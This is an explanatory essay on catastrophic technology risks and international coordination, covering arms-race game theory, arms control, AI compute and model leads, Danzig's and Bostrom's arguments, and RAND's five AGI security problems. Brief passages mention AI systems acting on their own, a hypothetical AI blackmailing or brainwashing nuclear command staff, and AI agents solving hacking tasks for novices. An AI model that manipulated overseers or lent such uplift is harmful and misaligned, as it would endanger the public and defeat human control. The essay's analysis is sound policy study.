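# Catastrophic security risks from new technologies and international coordination on AI

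## How a new technology can become a catastrophic security risk

Since 1945, when the United States built and used the first atomic bombs, security analysts have argued that some new technologies could cause disasters that no state can prevent alone. They first made this argument about nuclear weapons, later about engineered diseases, and more recently about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Part of the difficulty is political, because a government can regulate its own laboratories but not a rival's, and the rival may have good reason to distrust an offer of mutual restraint. Attempts to overcome this difficulty range from the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy to the talks on AI that the United States and China were holding eighty years later.

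### Catastrophic risks and threat models

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a state's security, up to and including human extinction. Writers set the lower limit differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the typical scale as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines a catastrophe as an event that requires the highest levels of state response and at first overwhelms that response. It defines an existential disaster as one that would overwhelm every state at once. CNAS advises officials to distinguish the two because experts disagree sharply about extinction and much less about risks such as a biological attack.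 That is sensible advice for drafting policy, but the distinction matters less for the question of cooperation, which arises for both.

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and with what capabilities. For example, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. According to Chin, investigators concluded that the sender had access to sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, harvest, dry and store highly purified spores. A threat model of this attack would include the sender, the steps and the capabilities they required, and each step is a point where someone might have stopped the attack. Chin prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat" suggests an enemy and some disasters have none. Here, "threat model" is used in a broader sense that includes accidents.

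Security agencies often summarise all this as risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, a formula that the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also adopts. Because the terms are multiplied, reducing any one of them reduces the risk. Vaccination made people far less vulnerable to polio without eliminating the virus. Hotlines between nuclear powers reduced the danger of misreading a crisis, and treaties that capped arsenals limited the damage a war could do. The Federation cautions that the formula is a rule of thumb because the three terms affect one another, as when attackers adapt to defences.

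### Four routes to disaster

The most direct route is deliberate attack by a state. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb in August 1945, three weeks after first testing one.

A new technology can cause serious harm by accident, without an attacker. On 6 May 2010 one very large sell order on an American futures market set off a wave of selling by automated trading programs. Share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion of market value. Nobody died in this "Flash Crash", so it shows how such an accident can happen but not how catastrophic one could be. Chin points out that the collapse took minutes, after a move to automated high-speed trading that had taken years. Some events combine accident and attack. NotPetya, malicious software that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread by itself through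 connected networks in 2017 and, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, did damage far beyond its original target.

A technology can also put destructive power into the hands of small groups or individuals. The anthrax letters are the standard example. They killed five people, a small number by the standards of war, partly because few people had the skills and equipment to carry out such an attack. The fear is that a technology that makes those skills easy to acquire will multiply the number of people who could.

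The last route is war caused by fear of falling behind, which can happen even if nobody uses the new technology. The German foreign secretary later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged an early war because Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and Germany could not expect to beat it after that. Historians still dispute how far this reasoning determined events. The pattern is common enough that theorists study it. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay on why states negotiate over weapons, cites some who hold that war becomes more likely when a dominant power tries to stop a rising one from overtaking it.

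### The security dilemma

Fear of this kind can trap governments that want only safety in a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they arm in turn. The table shows this for two states, A and B, that each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each outcome has a score for each state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B arms |
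|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 3 by holding back and 4 by arming. If B arms, A scores 1 by holding back and 2 by arming. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both arm and each scores 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each side would still gain by breaking the promise.

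A government may rank being ahead (the 4) above being level out of caution rather than greed, because it cannot be sure of the other's intentions. Suppose instead that both governments put mutual restraint first, so that the 3s and 4s change places. A will then hold back if it is confident enough that B will too. Otherwise it will still arm to avoid the worst outcome, the 1, so mistrust alone is enough to produce the arms race.

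The result changes if each state can see what the other does in time to match it. A can then offer to hold back for as long as B does. If B knows that A will notice and respond, the two outcomes in which only one state holds back are no longer available, and the remaining choice is between 3 each and 2 each.

In practice there is a delay between cheating and discovery, and its length matters. Let the scores in the first table be yearly and count ten years. Two states that hold back throughout collect 30 each. A state that arms secretly from the start, with discovery after one year and an arms race from then on, collects 4 + (9 × 2) = 22. If the secret lasts *k* years, the cheat's total is 4*k* + 2(10 − *k*), or 20 + 2*k*, which passes 30 only when *k* is more than five. Quick detection therefore makes restraint the better bet even for a selfish state. (A fixed end date weakens the effect.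 A state that waits and cheats only in the tenth year collects 31, with no time left for a reply.)

The incentive to cheat depends as much on the value of a head start as on how long detection takes. Suppose a one-year head start is worth 20 instead of 4, because the technology lets one side win before the other can respond. Cheating and being discovered after a year now yields 20 + 18 = 38, so detection that was fast enough to deter cheating before is now too slow. Arms-control specialists call this danger "breakout", in which a state leaves an agreement, openly or secretly, and gains the forbidden capability before others can respond. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is over whether the value of a head start is closer to 4 or to 20.

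### Arms control and verification

Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on weapons or military technology, or on how they use them. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement, for example with satellites or inspectors. It provides the visibility listed as necessary in the table, but access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to a rival.

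States sign such agreements for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three, each resting on a different view of what causes war:

- **Disarmament.** On this view arms industries and the military culture around them push countries into war, and the aim is to shrink both. Supporters often accept small steps. Many praised the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, though it bound only two countries.
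- **Stability.** Here the culprit is a type of weapon, the kind that rewards whoever strikes first. The aim is to limit such weapons while leaving defences alone. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty restricted fortified bases in the Pacific as well as battleships, to make attack across the ocean harder.
- **Advantage.** If certain states are the danger, the aim is to keep them weaker. The Treaty of Versailles did this to Germany after the First World War.

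An agreement can serve more than one purpose. The interwar naval limits were meant to stabilize the Pacific, and they also held Japan to 60% of the naval strength allowed to either the United States or Britain. The essay's main historical claim is that successful agreements have usually had backers who wanted different things from them. A willingness to negotiate is therefore weak evidence of a willingness to cooperate. Japan and Germany, for example, both later cheated on their naval commitments.

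Critics doubt that anyone can reliably sort weapons into dangerous and harmless kinds. This problem for stability recurs with newer technologies, and it is worse for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. A laboratory or a data centre may have many purposes, while a missile silo has only one. Rivals have found it easier to cooperate when every country benefits, no matter who pays, as with the eradication of a disease.

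### How companies build frontier AI, and who leads

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building such a model starts with specialised chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in America's AI data centres, and chips from the US company Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Global AI computing power has more than tripled each year since 2022.

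The chips sit in data centres that are hard to hide. Drawing partly on satellite images, *Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, and cost about $6.4 billion. The site has only 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

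A developer uses a data centre for a training run, the computation in which a model learns from data. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training software has the model predict a piece of the data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The computing power this uses, counted in operations, is called compute. A further stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks. Developers increasingly look to this stage for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international expert review.

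Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, run and build on, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks these "open-weight" models. Nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. This complicates an agreement between rivals, because the bulky, expensive and visible part of the process comes before the dangerous model exists, and the finished model fits on a few disks.

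The bulky hardware that AI needs is very unevenly spread across countries. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Ownership is even more uneven. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Smuggled chips could raise China's share. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, and its middle estimate would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

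Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes their Chinese competitors as a changing group of dozens of companies. In September, when the Chinese companies seemed to be catching up fast, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) singled out Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

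How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the test. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that in early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Six weeks earlier, the same Kimi model had trailed the leader by only three points, 55 to 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In between, Artificial Analysis made its test harder and Anthropic released a stronger model.

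Time is a steadier measure of the gap than points. Using a scale designed for comparisons over time, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found Kimi 93 days behind the best public American model on 3 December. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. Three to eight months is a fair summary of the American lead in models the public can use. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so neither government can determine the true gap from a public ranking.

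The same questions apply to each of the cases that follow, whether they involve bombs, germs, missiles or AI. What did people fear, and how did they think it could happen? Who had to cooperate to prevent it? What could one party check about another? What did the checks reveal, including things the other side had wanted to keep secret? What happened afterwards?

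## Technology Roulette (2018): why military superiority may not bring security

In the arms race scored above, a state does best when it has the new weapon and its rival does not. Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, doubts that this position is as safe as it looks in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report for American defence officials. He accepts the officials' reasons for wanting better technology than any possible enemy, but he thinks a state that pursues superiority should expect to lose some security.

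### Danzig's argument

Danzig starts from four properties of modern military technology. It is complex, with more parts than one person can follow, and opaque, so that even its operators cannot see why it does what it does. It is novel, so nobody has a record of how it fails. It is also interactive, meaning that systems affect one another, including rival systems that one's own side has not examined. Danzig expects these properties to lead to accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which is behaviour that arises from the combination of parts even when each part works as designed. The Flash Crash of 2010 is a civilian example. He concludes that the American security establishment will, on a number of occasions, lose control of what it creates.

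Military superiority does not help prevent accidental disasters. It is usually justified as a way to deter attack, but deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to do harm, and an engineer who overlooks a fault is not making that decision.

Superiority also does not last. Danzig observes that new technologies almost always spread soon after they are developed, and that later owners are likely to have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. Each new owner adds systems that can fail or interact with others. A pathogen or computer virus that one country releases by mistake can affect every country. A state that innovates more successfully should therefore expect more of this shared risk.

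A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose one careful state owns a technology with a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that harms everyone. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. If four less careful owners also have the technology, each with a 3 percent chance a year, and the accidents are independent, the 20-year figure rises to 1 − (0.99 × 0.97⁴)²⁰, or 93 percent. If the careful state then halves its own accident rate, the figure falls only to 92 percent, so most of the safety it could still gain depends on what the other four do.

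### The record of accidents

Danzig rests his case on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, of which the nuclear record is the longest. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents, but that count depends on an official definition of "accident". A 1970s study cited in the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* found that incidents between 1950 and 1968 involved at least 1,200 American weapons. None of these events caused a nuclear explosion. In the best-known case, a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Three of the four safety devices on one bomb failed, and a safety engineer who later reviewed the accident wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The accident can be read as proof that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed.

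Accidents are more frequent in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, incidents that may expose workers to pathogens happen often even in high-security laboratories, and a worker with an undetected infection can carry it outside. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the journalist Alison Young described how a facility at Dugway accidentally sent live anthrax to laboratories across the United States and abroad over many years. The interview also attributes the 1977 influenza pandemic to a vaccine trial that went wrong. If that is right, the pandemic is a clear example of one country's mistake harming the rest of the world.

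Digital systems fail in ways that are harder to see. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept it because of a software timing error that grew worse the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours the battery's clock was wrong by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place.

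*Machine Failing* uses the Patriot case to argue against "normal accident" theory, which is close to Danzig's view and holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will sometimes fail whatever their operators do. The article instead attributes the failure to how armed forces buy and develop software. Dhahran fits this explanation rather well, because the Army already had a corrected version of the program, which reached the base the day after the attack. Danzig sees no way to eliminate such accidents or even to stop the risk from growing. But the Patriot case suggests that ordinary competence, such as faster updates and more attention to users' complaints, could prevent a fair number of them, although it would do less about effects that no user has yet seen.

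### Why a human in the loop may not help

Danzig thinks that keeping a human "in the loop", with the final say over the use of force, offers little benefit, and less as time goes on. Officials usually offer this assurance when people worry about automated weapons. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based partly on an interview with him, explains the main difficulty. Most modern combatants see a screen rather than the enemy, and the computer that recommends an action has also assembled the picture on the screen, so the person is hardly an independent check.

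Operators may also have no time to overrule an automated system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British jet as hostile, its crew did not override the decision to fire, and both airmen died. The Army then ordered Patriot batteries off automatic mode. One unit misunderstood a later order, accidentally switched the mode back on, and killed an American pilot.

Automation also erodes the skills that its human operators are supposed to supply. On 1 June 2009, the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disengaged and, according to a separate Breaking Defense article, handed full control to a crew who were not ready for it. The junior pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. A specialist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot similarly wrote in an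 essay for CNAS (2017) that the role automation leaves to people is hard to prepare for and perform.

Danzig's largest example, the German army's mobilisation plan of 1914, predates computers. The plan was so intricate that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without also attacking France, his generals told him it was impossible. The general in charge of the railways later wrote a book to show that it could have been done. If anything, this strengthens the example, because the people running the system disagreed about what it could do.

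The best-known counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 saw a satellite warning of five American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm. But Petrov had a few minutes to think, and he had a reason to doubt the warning that did not come from the machine, because he did not believe a real attack would begin with only five missiles. Human control is most valuable when people have both time and independent grounds for doubt, and faster and more capable systems tend to remove these conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about current military AI, predicting that short decision times and people's habit of trusting automated advice will lead human supervisors to approve that advice without scrutiny.

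### What Danzig asks governments to do

Some of the advice in *Technology Roulette* concerns a state's own conduct. It recommends that the armed forces shift some of their effort from preparing for enemies to preparing for accidents, and that they design systems that fail gently. It argues that this should happen before anyone depends on the technology, citing the insecurity of the world's computers as evidence that adding control afterwards is costly and perhaps impossible. Computer insecurity remains a problem. In June 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reported that the US National Academies had called for stronger security practices across society because AI was expanding what attackers could do.

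Danzig's CNAS report also reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny, then director of an American intelligence research agency, used before starting a programme. He considered how long a major rival, or a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources, would need to turn the technology into a weapon. He also considered whether the United States would regret having developed the technology if someone stole it, and how a foreign intelligence service might misread the project. Answering these questions means planning from the start for the loss of a monopoly on the technology.

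The more demanding advice is to help opponents stay in control of their own weapons. Danzig lists agreed systems for reporting accidents, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. He told Breaking Defense that nuclear arms control, though laborious and imperfect, had made the world safer. It had given rivals hotlines and inspections, and nine states had nuclear weapons instead of the dozens many experts had expected in the 1960s. He conceded that nuclear weapons were easier to control, because they cannot copy themselves or rewrite their own controls. The understanding on military AI that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in 2026 is a modest step of the kind he recommended.

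Many of these measures need less verification than limits on weapons do, because a state benefits from installing a better safety device whether or not its rival does the same. Accident reporting is the exception, because a rival can learn from an honest report what the state has been building and how well it works. The Soviet Union hid a major anthrax leak for more than a decade, and a reporting agreement would have to overcome the same motive for secrecy.

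### Bostrom's urn

A year after Danzig's report, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on the dangers of invention in general. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

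His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it. Nor could governments remove glass and metal from the world. Enough people would use the method, out of hatred, greed or curiosity, to ruin hundreds of cities.

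The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

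Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a world can be vulnerable:

| Type | His example | Why disaster follows | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Among billions of people, some want mass destruction and can now cause it | Policing that stops people before they act, in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first survives | Powerful states have strong incentives to attack | An authority that can bind states |
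| 2b | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15 or 20°C, not 3°C | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | An authority that can bind states, with enforcement at home |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into a different form of matter | Everyone involved underestimates the danger | Caution by the first user and by everyone who follows |

Bostrom's discussion suggests that Danzig's accidents belong mostly under Type 2a rather than Type 0, even though nobody intends them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had shown a 1 percent chance and scientists had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear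 that Hitler would not wait. Igniting the atmosphere would then have been an accident, but rivalry would have led them to take the risk. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could put a leading developer in the same position.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Danzig says that nobody can do so reliably. One reason is that an estimate can rest on a false assumption, as it did in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen-bomb test in 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15, and its fallout reached more than 600 people. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, and the other contributed more. Their range allowed for errors in the calculation but not for an error in that assumption.

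Decades of study have not settled the odds of nuclear war either, and estimates based on the same history differ widely. Bostrom cites a 2013 analysis of near misses that put the chance of the two superpowers avoiding nuclear war below 50 percent. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had carried a risk of between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was always very low.

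Experts also disagree about how dangerous new technology will make small groups. *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018), a volume from one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, argues that new technology will make terrorists gradually more dangerous but is unlikely to give them strategic power, and that only nuclear weapons are potential "game changers". A contributor to the volume warns that intelligence agencies have incentives to exaggerate dramatic threats, such as biological attack. These views are a useful corrective to Bostrom's thought experiments, but they date from early 2018. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that by May 2026 AI systems had found thousands of flaws in software that people had thought secure, and developers were keeping their best models from the public.

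Frequent small failures are easier to measure, if someone counts them. Young told 80,000 Hours that no universal system tracks accidents and infections in laboratories, so basic figures are missing for one of the most worrying technologies. Danzig's reporting agreements would help with this, but they would do little to quantify the risk of a disaster that has never happened. His case for caution has to rest on the direction in which the risk is moving, which is easier to defend than any figure.

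### Does a lead buy safety?

Danzig shows that military superiority brings more accidents, but superiority might still be worth having if it prevents wars. Its supporters can point to the 1991 Gulf War, the same war as Dhahran, when precision weapons, stealth aircraft and advanced sensors helped an American-led coalition drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait after 100 hours of ground fighting, with very few losses of its own. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* treats the campaign as evidence that the American investment of the 1970s and 1980s had worked. Mahmood similarly concludes that dominance in AI means national security.

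A second argument for superiority is that a state far ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. The invented numbers above give this some support, since the chance of an accident falls from 93 to 76 percent if the careful state keeps the technology to itself for the first ten of the 20 years. If it keeps the technology to itself for only six months, the chance is still 92 percent. The American lead in public AI models is three to eight months. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and Bostrom notes that even without spies the Soviet Union would have needed only a year or two more.

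Some supporters of military superiority concede that new technologies will spread. *Technology and National Security* (Bitounis and Price, 2019) collects essays on how to keep America's technological edge, and its introduction advises the government to presume that whatever it develops will eventually reach everyone, even individuals. A scholar interviewed in *New Tech Old Traps* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) called American superiority in the newest military technologies "presumed", because nobody knows whether America is ahead and China is pursuing the same technologies.

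A country that leads in AI but feels pursued may not use its lead for safety. A CNAS commentary (2019) argues that the perception of a race, which will push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, is a greater danger than a country falling behind. Bostrom also doubts the value of caution by one state, since it does nothing against a technology that any individual can misuse and may not help much when several states have reasons to continue.

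Bostrom's hypothesis does allow for a more extreme kind of superiority. It would be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. Given Danzig's argument, though, it is unclear how a superpower could become that dominant without setting off the race that both writers fear.

### Surveillance, world government and the danger of tyranny

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them insufficient. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is worthwhile but mostly provides more time. Reducing the number of people with apocalyptic motives would achieve surprisingly little. Nobody knows whether a future technology would need a thousand such people to devastate civilization or only one, so Bostrom spreads the probability evenly over several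 orders of magnitude. Halving the number of such people lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which reduces the risk by just 5 to 10 percent if the uncertainty covers three to six orders.

That leaves "extremely effective preventive policing" and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. No state could opt out, even to protect a constitutional right to privacy, if a single malicious act inside its borders could kill billions.

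The obvious objection is that this machinery would be very useful to a tyrant. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is moving towards "easy nukes" and warns that relying too heavily on governance is harmful. Tyranny could itself reasonably be called a catastrophe. Surveillance might also enlarge the apocalyptic residual by radicalising some of the people under it.

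Bostrom accepts most of this. He writes that ubiquitous surveillance could protect despots and let an intolerant majority interfere in people's private lives, and that a world government would be a single point of failure, with no rival system left to learn from. He claims only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in favour of these measures, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He does not say whether the measures would be good on balance. He also does not argue that the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

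Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears before building a surveillance system. The superpowers openly feared nuclear war for decades, yet achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days before it was needed. One could build the system in advance, leave it mostly switched off, and require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it. Bostrom admits that this would still be "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that a project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

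That reply works only if the safeguards hold for as long as the system exists, and Bostrom leaves open how likely that is. Danzig's evidence also casts some doubt on it, because a worldwide network of sensors and AI would be complex, opaque, novel and interactive, and the officers watching the screens would be humans in the loop. For the near term, Bostrom recommends smaller measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and leaving the manufacture of DNA to a few closely monitored suppliers. He warns that these would protect against only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

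## RAND's five security problems of artificial general intelligence (2025)

Danzig and Bostrom wrote about new technology in general. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd applied similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Both work at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the American government on strategy since the early Cold War. A month later Mitre (2025) presented their list of five problems to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

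Mitre argued that AGI was plausible and that its consequences would be serious enough to justify planning for it, though he did not predict when it would arrive. The five problems he identified are decisive weapons that emerge suddenly, shifts in national power, non-experts able to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability on the way to AGI.

### Sudden decisive weapons

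Mitre's example of a "wonder weapon" is a cyberattack. An AI system becomes extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer networks. The first state to get it uses it in a single attack that disables a rival's ability to strike back through cyberspace. That state can then attack or make demands more freely, and the military balance in an important region changes. Other states hurry to get the same weapon. In the scoring used earlier for states A and B, a one-year head start is worth 20 in this case instead of 4.

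Cyberattacks have rarely had effects on that scale. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers could not confidently predict what an operation would do, complex secrecy rules hampered them, and they had too few experts to run many sophisticated attacks. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts, which he considers the tightest limit. AI systems have already found thousands of exploitable flaws, but defenders can use the same systems to find and repair them. A government would also need great confidence that a decisive strike would work before ordering one, and AI does less to remove that uncertainty.

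The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any such weapon could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. His chapter appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon describes how countries could counter advances in AI. If AI could break into a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect it from outside networks. If AI perfected missile defence, the country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A general could also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result.

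A first strike would also be a very complex operation that nobody could test at full scale. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and a single weapon can destroy a city.

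The attacker's best hope would be a single fault that disabled all the weapons at once, so the command system is especially important. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run that system, though he suspects the world would then have worse problems. He also accepts that states will build more weapons if AI seems to threaten the ones they have, and that this could itself be dangerous.

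### Shifts in national power

AGI might change the balance of power without producing a decisive weapon. Widespread military adoption could make it easier to find enemy forces than to hide one's own, or make large numbers of cheap weapons more useful than a few precise ones. It could also change how centralized command should be. Countries that adapt well would gain influence over those that adapt badly. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. The Chinese armed forces seem to take a similar view. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, identify integration as the key to China's goal of "intelligentized" forces.

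If adoption matters most, the first country to reach AGI may not benefit most from it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects AI to cause frequent accidents and disruption, which will reduce its benefits. The important measure is the net benefit a country accumulates over many years. Suppose AI is worth 10 units a year to any country that has it. The leader adopts it carelessly and loses 4 units a year to accidents, while a more careful rival starts two years later and loses only 2. The leader gains 6 units a year and the rival 8, so both have 48 units at the end of the eighth year, and the rival is ahead after that.

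Jackson's argument gives governments a selfish reason to invest in safety. But it depends on the late starter having a chance to catch up, which a country with a wonder weapon might not allow.

Fearon raises a different doubt about this problem, arguing that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, AGI could greatly change who is rich and influential without allowing one great power to conquer another. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons.

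### Non-experts and weapons of mass destruction

The third problem is that AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that teaches untrained people the specific steps for making a dangerous weapon, so more people could attempt an attack. Mitre points out that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it, but he expects AI agents to narrow the gap because they carry out tasks as well as give advice.

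In hacking, the gap has already narrowed a great deal. In 2025 RAND researchers asked volunteers, some with a background in cybersecurity, to break into practice computer systems. Even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, the volunteers almost never succeeded at the harder tasks, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. The researchers then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, using the models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each task in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, from instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

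The practice systems had nobody defending them, so the test probably overstates what a novice could do to a well-run bank or power company. AI also helps defenders, which such tests do not measure. Many organisations are slow to install security patches, though, and Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already.

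The evidence on biological weapons is less clear, partly because nobody can safely test a whole attack. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote in the Perry World House and RAND volume that leading AI companies had begun to see their models make sophisticated attacks easier. He expected AI to make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten crisis exercises with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. The response participants favoured depended on whether they thought AI merely added to existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally.

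The main reason for doubt is that a biological attack requires physical work. An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which the sender of the anthrax letters had. AI advice may therefore increase the danger from someone who has a laboratory more than from someone who doesn't.

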